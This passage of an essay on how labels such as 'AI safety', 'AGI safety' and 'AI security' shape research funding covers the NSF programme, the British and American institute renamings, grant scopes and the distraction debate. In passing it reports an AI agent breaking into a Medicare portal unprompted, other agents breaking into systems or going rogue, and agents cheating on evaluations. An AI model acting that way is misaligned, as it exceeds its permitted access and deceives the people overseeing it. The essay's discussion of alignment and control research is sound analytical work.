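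The calculation includes only benefits to AGI safety. Someone who cares just as much about car crashes would count the full value of the $95 million and have no reason to prefer the separate label.

### Using both names at once

Fundraisers can use both labels. If they raise $100 million for AI safety, of which $5 million goes to AGI safety, and separately raise $10 million for AGI safety, then AGI safety gets $15 million directly, plus any benefit from the other $95 million. That is better for AGI safety than using either label alone, provided the other work does no harm.

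The two appeals may interfere with each other, though. Reviewers in the broad programme may tell AGI researchers to apply to the specialist fund instead, so that *s* falls to zero. AGI safety would then get $10 million directly, still more than the $5 million it would get under the broad label alone. A separate field might also lead some donors to think that "AI safety" had become a cause for people who fear superintelligence, and to give less. If the broad label then raised only $80 million and none of it went to AGI safety, using both labels would give AGI safety 10 + 80*t* million dollars, compared with 5 + 95*t* million for the broad label alone. Using both would be better only if *t* were below one-third.

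People who think most safety work carries over to AGI should therefore be more careful about putting off the broad label's donors, since they would lose more by setting up a separate fund than people who think little carries over.

### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

We can try the calculation on a real American government programme, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which invited proposals for research on systems that contain machine-learning components. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years, on about nine awards a year of up to $1.5 million each. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of this and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence. This was close to the arrangement Sharkey had hoped for, with a government agency and a funder worried about AGI paying for research under a broad name.

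The call for proposals was broad enough for AGI safety research. Its list of undesirable behaviours included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which fairly describes Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. It mentioned the need to interpret a model's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary testing would miss, and it covered general-purpose models that developers could later adapt to many uses.

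NSF guarded against some kinds of relabelling. It ruled out proposals that would make a system safer mainly by making it more accurate, and proposals that applied existing machine-learning methods without addressing safety. Every applicant had to say in plain English what safety meant for the system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how to check it. NSF would return without review any application that left out a required section. Meeting these requirements took more work than a materials scientist usually needed to add "nano" to a title in 2001.

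But some of the rules favoured work on present-day systems. Applicants for grants above $800,000 had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system. Such experiments are easy to run on a drone or a chatbot, but not possible on a superintelligence, since none exists. Research on Fallenstein's toy models would have had trouble qualifying for these grants.

NSF announced the first awards, $10.9 million for 11 projects, most of which concern robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems. A team at the University of Virginia would look for rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley would work mainly on power systems. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes another, which would assess whether an autonomous system will avoid hazards such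 as collisions with vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians.

Two of the 11 projects deal with generative AI. One, Harvard University's *A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term*, aims for mathematical assurance that systems like ChatGPT will behave as intended. In the other, researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois would assess the safety of programs that generate text and similar sequences, to prevent bias and align AI with human values.

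The announcement doesn't list how much each project received, so we can only estimate *s* by counting projects. The estimate is 1/11, or about 9%, if only the Harvard project counts as AGI safety, and about 18% if both generative projects do. Because the call capped each award at $1.5 million, the true figures can't be above 14% and 28%. Also counting the two projects on general methods for safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, would raise the estimate to 36%.

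These estimates treat the first round as typical, and the second round seems to have been mixed as well. Siebel School's *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* describes a project on language models that give false, inconsistent or harmful answers, for instance to patients. deep-real's *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle* is the website of a project on self-driving cars, but it lists papers on explaining the decisions of models that handle both images and text. A project with a narrow title can therefore include work that is useful for more general systems, so some narrow projects may have a high *t*.

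A 9% share of the whole $20 million would be $1.8 million for AGI safety, and an 18% share would be $3.6 million. Both are less than the $5 million that Open Philanthropy put in. On these estimates, money meant for risks from advanced AI paid for work on cars and power grids, which is the opposite of the overflow Sharkey predicted.

Open Philanthropy may still have got good value. If it would otherwise have spent $5 million directly on AGI safety, *N* is 5 and *B* is 20. The programme was the better choice if *t* was above about 18% on the lower estimate of *s*, or above 8% on the higher one. These thresholds hold only if NSF would have spent none of its own $15 million on similar research without the partnership. If NSF would have spent half of that anyway, only $12.5 million of the programme was new, and the threshold on the lower estimate rises to 34%. If NSF would have spent all of it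 anyway, Open Philanthropy would have done better to fund AGI safety directly, unless the other work was just as useful to AGI safety.

McAleese's funding total for work on advanced AI included the programme's full $10 million a year, but by the estimates here, only $0.9 million to $1.8 million of that should have been included.

*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, from a February 2025 meeting, says that most of the programme's grant-holders had backgrounds in control theory, formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification) or cyber-physical systems, which combine software with machinery. Control engineers had long defined safety as keeping a system within a set of safe states, such as those in which a drone doesn't hit the ceiling, so it would be unfair to call the programme a case of relabelling. When a funder offers money for "safety"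 without saying which kind, people who already use the word are well placed to get it.

To widen the range of participants, the workshop's organisers also invited specialists in language models and machine learning theory. One of the four working groups discussed attacks on language models and AI agents, although the original call had excluded research on defending systems against adversaries. A broad programme can thus move towards general-purpose systems after the first grants go out, much as Rip and Voß would expect of a young field with unsettled boundaries.

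AGI safety can also get a much larger share under a broad name if the funder asks for AGI safety work. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists the oversight of AI systems "with superhuman capabilities" among its aims, alongside projects on misinformation and cybersecurity. "Trustworthy AI" is at least as vague as "AI safety", so the wording of the call and the choice of reviewers probably affect *s* more than the name does.

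### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Researchers who study present harms have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction takes attention and money from their work. The complaint became common in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms first shifts resources and lawmakers' attention.

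The complaint continued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which quotes Meredith Whittaker telling a conference in Lisbon that AI was already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power. The paper also argues that fears of extinction lack evidence, because strategic misalignment and self-improving AI hadn't appeared. Incidents like the Medicare breach make that argument harder to defend, but even if it were right, it wouldn't settle the funding question. Whether or not a fear is well founded, it can take money away from work on present harms or attract money that would never have gone to that work.

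*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the distraction argument step by step. One version holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which draws attention away from the harm AI is doing. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and rapid progress then made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, it wouldn't follow that anybody neglected present harms as a result. The argument is stronger when applied to technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, since that could well distract from current problems.

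Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on public opinion in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening passages, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated various risks.

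As expected, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms went up by 0.18 points. People in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

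One exception came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also did not reappear in the third study, which had 4,800 participants. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about biased or misleading AI, at least straight away.

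The survey experiments are much weaker evidence about money. Someone filling in a survey can give every risk a high rating, but a foundation with $10 million can't give the full amount to each of two causes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms.

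The evidence from governments' attention in 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order that October covered many present harms, including fraud and lost jobs. At the British government's AI Safety Summit the next month, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects connected to existential risk. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

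Some grants for work on present harms grew after talk of extinction surged in the spring of 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also studies present harms, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. That November ten American foundations said they would give more than $200 million to such work, though they didn't say by when.

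These figures count against the claim that talk of extinction had dried up the funding, but they can't rule out a smaller effect. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may have been well under way before the spring. Interest in every aspect of AI also jumped after ChatGPT, and the grants might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Money given out of fear of extreme outcomes can also fund work on ordinary harms. Part of Open Philanthropy's $5 million may have gone to the project at UCLA and Illinois, which aims, among other things, to prevent discrimination. Similarly, by 2006 research on nanotechnology's effects on society received nearly a tenth of direct American federal spending on nanotechnology. Tahan thinks the original reason was fear of Drexler's machines, including the idea that they might multiply until they had consumed the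 world. Yet 80% of that money went to research on environmental and toxic effects, such as what happens when nanoparticles build up in the body.

Talking about present harms may also be the better way to win public support for safety. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to want a broad name, because it would make the harms the public responds to part of the same cause.

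Whether funding for AGI safety reduces funding for narrow-AI safety, or the reverse, depends mostly on the funder. A donor who gives only to prevent extinction would probably not have paid for a study of biased hiring software, so that donor's grants take nothing from such a study. But if an agency has a fixed budget for "AI safety", each award for work on superintelligence leaves less for work on hiring software, and vice versa. A shared name could therefore make the complaint about distraction more accurate than it was in 2023, if it leads funders to put both kinds of work in one budget.

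## What happened when funders and governments changed the name?

If a field's name affects its funding, the funding should change when the name does. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and renamed it again in autumn 2026. Philanthropies have renamed programmes too. Organisations seldom change only a name, so for each case we have to ask whether a new policy would have had the same effects under the old name.

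### Accidents and attacks

Engineers usually separate safety, which is about accidents, from security, which is about deliberate attacks. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise may garble the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. Bob repeats the calculation on the text he receives, and if he gets a different number, he knows something went wrong. But the checksum is useless against Eve, who intercepts the message, rewrites it and attaches the correct checksum for her version. To detect her changes, Alice and Bob need a calculation that also uses a secret key.

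AI safety is a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security is its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car might be safe in ordinary traffic but easy to hack, and a biased medical system might harm some patients even if it protects its data well. Lin and colleagues count extinction caused by a misaligned superintelligence as a safety problem because nobody would have intended it.

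Lin and colleagues hope that distinguishing AI safety from AI security will help funders divide their money between the two kinds of threat. It would help with some projects, but many events involve both. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal without being told to, the breach was a safety failure for OpenAI and a security failure for the Australians who ran the portal. Misuse is also hard to place. Lin and colleagues treat deliberate misuse as a security matter, but their formal definition covers only attacks on the AI system itself, which excludes someone asking an unguarded model how to grow a pathogen.

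German *Sicherheit* and Chinese *anquan* can each mean either safety or security, so a translator into either language would have to explain what Britain changed.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Safety Institute began with a broad idea of its field. *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, the call for its first grants, described the aim of AI safety as protecting society from "present and future harms". The institute's own research was narrower and had mostly covered how people might misuse AI models and how the models might cause harm by accident.

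Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better fitted the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would address. He also set up a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

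It is hard to tell how much work the institute gave up. Fortune (2025) reported that its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted the focus had been on security from the start. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Kyle said that the work "won't change". That is consistent with dropping bias if the institute had done little work on it. But the announcement made it harder for staff to take up the subject later, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned". The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the big AI companies, saw the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign of a turn towards defence.

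Soon after its name changed, the UK AI Security Institute began funding research on how to align a superintelligence, which the word "security" does not suggest. On 30 July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme for work on alignment and control. The institute's *How to apply* invited proposals to reduce "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems".

The programme started with just over £15 million and drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By February 2026, other funders had brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute had chosen 60 projects. That averages £450,000 per project, and about one in 13 applications succeeded.

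One award went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. To reduce the risk of deception, LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. The institute calls this groundwork for aligning superintelligent systems, so Fallenstein's 2015 project would have fit the programme.

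Kyle's letter, rather than the new name, explains why alignment stayed in scope. He told the committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Canada and Australia each still have an AI Safety Institute, and the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists both among the programme's funders, so governments can evidently fund alignment research under either name.

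In February 2026 the UK government expected a second round of these grants, and the UK AI Security Institute promised to open it that summer. The institute has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

The institute as a whole has done well. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, said that it had over a hundred technical experts. That October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test new AI systems, do research and develop technical standards.

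The word "security" may have helped win that money. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Chancellor, who sets the British budget, announced the funding after calling national security the first duty of any government. But by then several AI agents had broken into computer systems, so an institute with "safety" in its name might also have got the money.

The same Budget gave £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents where AI agents go rogue. An agent that goes wrong without an attacker's involvement is a safety problem under Lin and colleagues' definitions. The UK AI Security Institute's home page also features a study of how chatbots persuade people, a subject outside weapons and hacking. The term "AI security" is therefore starting to cover new kinds of harm, as Fearnley and Habli found "safety" had done.

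### America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American institute's original mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists the centre's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with AI developers and testing models for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. Staff would also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for back doors in the foreign ones, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The list does not include privacy or workforce skills.

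Observers disagreed about how much had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the institute's main role as more or less the same. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the survival of the "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

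FedScoop and MacKenzie are right about the centre's methods, since it still tests models and makes agreements with their developers. Carvao gives the better account of its purpose. The centre's tasks include ensuring American dominance of international AI standards, so it is no longer concerned only with preventing harm.

The word "demonstrable" could matter more to AGI safety than the loss of the word "safety". Someone who fears that a future system will escape human control can't demonstrate that risk with a system that doesn't exist yet. If officials read "demonstrable" strictly, much of the research on superintelligence would fall outside the centre's remit.

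The US centre's budget has hardly changed. The EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a community wiki and so a fairly weak source, puts the initial budget at $10 million in March 2024. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the centre still gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. A flat budget would be a small cut after inflation.

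Dropping "safety" therefore brought no visible increase in funding. It may have helped the centre survive under an administration that disliked the word, but we can't know whether the administration would have closed it under its old name. The centre has some support in Congress. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to write the centre into law, and that lawmakers want to authorise funding for it.

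### "Super Intelligence"

President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk pledges SpaceXSI rebrand after Trump's executive order* (2026). He thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The order commits the executive branch to using "SI" and not even acknowledging "AI" wherever the law permits, according to a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

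CAISI, which is housed in the standards agency NIST, then became CAISSI. Its official web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists almost the same tasks as in 2025 in almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that the order applies the new term to the same technologies that federal law already calls AI. This is probably about as close as a government will come to changing only the name.

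Most of the centre's troubles this year began before September. ABC News reports that a new director lost the job within days in April and that the replacement resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. The White House's involvement also began before September. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites a report from The Information.

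In October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The next month, two former government officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The new name probably didn't cause these steps, which came after the renaming but continue an arrangement that was already under way. It is too early to see any effect on the budget.

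The label "Super Intelligence" could still make calls for research harder to understand. Bostrom's "superintelligence" greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain, while the legal definition of AI also covers ordinary software that makes predictions or recommendations. A program that ranks job applicants is now "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. If an agency offered grants for "SI safety", researchers couldn't tell whether it meant hiring software or systems far more capable than humans. The government has given a specific name to a general category, the reverse of Sharkey's complaint that people gave a general name to one specific danger. However, the order asked officials to develop a possible new definition within 60 days, which could narrow the term again.

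The centre's remit still includes the word "demonstrable", but its staff don't seem to interpret it very strictly. NIST features their research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a subject that also concerns people who work on AGI safety.

### What the calls for proposals admit

Philanthropies attract less publicity when they rename the research they fund. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute sought research on "robust and beneficial" AI, and it funded both Ermon's work on probability estimates and Fallenstein's work on superintelligence. It later adopted a definition of "AI existential safety" that would cover Ermon's work only if he argued that poor probability estimates are a likely route to catastrophe. The institute changed the name and scope of the research it funds together, so we can't separate their effects.

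Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, but its Navigating Transformative AI fund doesn't have "safety" in its name. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

The table compares the scope of seven programmes and suggests, for each, a project that would probably have trouble qualifying.

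| Programme | Scope | Would probably have trouble qualifying |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Robust and beneficial AI, including economics and weapons | Work that only makes AI more powerful |
| Future of Life Institute, existential safety | Likely causes of existential catastrophe and ways to prevent it | Ermon's project, without an argument about catastrophe |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK) | Risks from AI's place in infrastructure and society | Fallenstein's toy models |
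| Challenge Fund (UK) | Safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience | A study of biased hiring software |
| Alignment Project (UK) | Alignment and control | A better sensor for self-driving cars |
| AI resilience (OpenAI Foundation) | Pandemics, cybersecurity, model safety and young people | A study of biased hiring software |
| Trustworthy AI (Schmidt Sciences) | Fundamental science, including oversight of superhuman systems | Routine testing of a product |

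The titles are a poor guide to these differences. Fallenstein would have had a better chance of funding from the Alignment Project, run by an institute with "security" in its name, than from a programme with "AI Safety" in its title. Funders also use "resilience" differently. The OpenAI Foundation applies it to a list that includes the safety of models themselves, while the British Challenge Fund treats societal resilience and alignment as separate priorities.

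British officials didn't change their vocabulary much when their institute changed its name. The UK AI Security Institute opened the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the new name was announced in Munich, with grants of up to £200,000. The institute promised to tackle four "critical AI security challenges" but described the subject as "AI safety and security". The Systemic AI Safety Grants kept their title while 20 projects went ahead. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists the fund's four priorities, two of which, control and alignment, are standard subjects in AGI safety.

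A fund's scope statement affects who gets money more than its title does, but the funder's staff still have considerable discretion. The Challenge Fund also welcomed proposals on other topics relevant to developing AI safely and securely. In the Alignment Project, staff first checked whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful, and whether the team could do the work. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that the co-funders, which include Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropies, could then each score applications by their own criteria. Two funders could therefore prefer different projects under the same scope statement.

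A title may have more influence on who applies. The National Science Foundation asked for work on safety and received applications mostly from people who already used that word, such as control engineers. "Alignment" is more specialised, but people from other fields still applied. The 60 winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will apply the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems. For instance, they will study how a designer could shape a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets.

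Funding under a specialised title can also go to work that might make AI more capable. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford won a grant to study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network during training. With current optimisers, developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions a network will settle on. Their optimiser follows a known probability distribution, so developers might be able to steer training towards safer solutions. But the project will also test whether a change to the network's design can speed up training and improve performance.

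Someone who thinks AGI is coming too soon might see that part of the project as a drawback. A rule like the National Science Foundation's, against making systems safer mainly by making them more accurate, would do more to exclude such work than choosing between the names "alignment", "safety" and "security".

### Complaints from opposite sides

Earlier in the week of the British renaming, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety", and offered to talk about "AI opportunity" instead. *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI* quotes the passage. In Fortune's view, Kyle's message a few days later was very similar. The speech is unlikely to have caused the renaming by itself, because ministers probably needed more than a few days to agree on a new name and a new team with the Home Office, but they may have seen where American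 policy was heading.

Krueger thinks opponents have used AI safety's association with "wokeness" against it, and he blames this for some of the rebranding as "AI security". The two governments' statements fit his account fairly well. Lutnick complained about censorship, and Kyle's department distanced itself from work on bias and freedom of speech, but both governments kept the tests for hacking and weapons. If the controversial subjects had belonged to a field with another name, neither government would have had that reason to drop the word "safety". But both also wanted to sound keen on economic growth, and might have dropped the word anyway.

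Andrew Ng, who wrote *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI*, dislikes the term "AI safety" for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks the 2023 AI Safety Summit wasted time on science-fiction fears and slowed AI in Europe. He would still act against harmful uses such as misinformation and addictive apps, but under the name "responsible AI".

In *The difference between AI safety and responsible AI*, Ng compares AI to a laptop. Nobody talks about "laptop safety", he argues, because whether a laptop does harm depends on how somebody uses it. An unsafe aeroplane, by contrast, is likely to have an accident even with a skilled and attentive pilot. The distinction is useful, but some AI agents, such as the one that broke into the Medicare portal, are more like the aeroplane.

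A grant programme called "responsible AI" would suit researchers who study how companies and users apply the technology. A researcher studying why a model pursues the wrong goal would have to argue that developers are responsible for finding out. That argument is reasonable, and Ng accepts that people have a duty not to build harmful applications. But reviewers who shared his opinion of the 2023 summit would probably give little funding to work on superintelligence.

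A separate name would protect AGI safety from complaints like Lutnick's but not from Ng's, because AGI safety is the part he objects to. Bias researchers would avoid Ng's criticism but still face Lutnick's.

The American public seems to like the word "safety" more than its government does. Tom's Hardware cites a 2026 poll in which 79% of Americans thought AI safety more important than having frontier models. It's unclear from the poll what they took "AI safety" to include, or whether they would have answered differently about "AI security" or "AGI safety". British ministers have gone back to using the word. When they announced the new money in October 2026, Narayan spoke of leading the world "in AI safety and security".

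A pollster could measure the effect of the name alone by describing the same research programme to everyone and randomly varying only its name. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't do this, because they gave people headlines about different subjects. If about half the public would support the programme under one name, the pollster would need roughly 1,600 people per name for an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference. The public is large enough for such a poll, but the group of people who decide where most philanthropic money goes is far too small.
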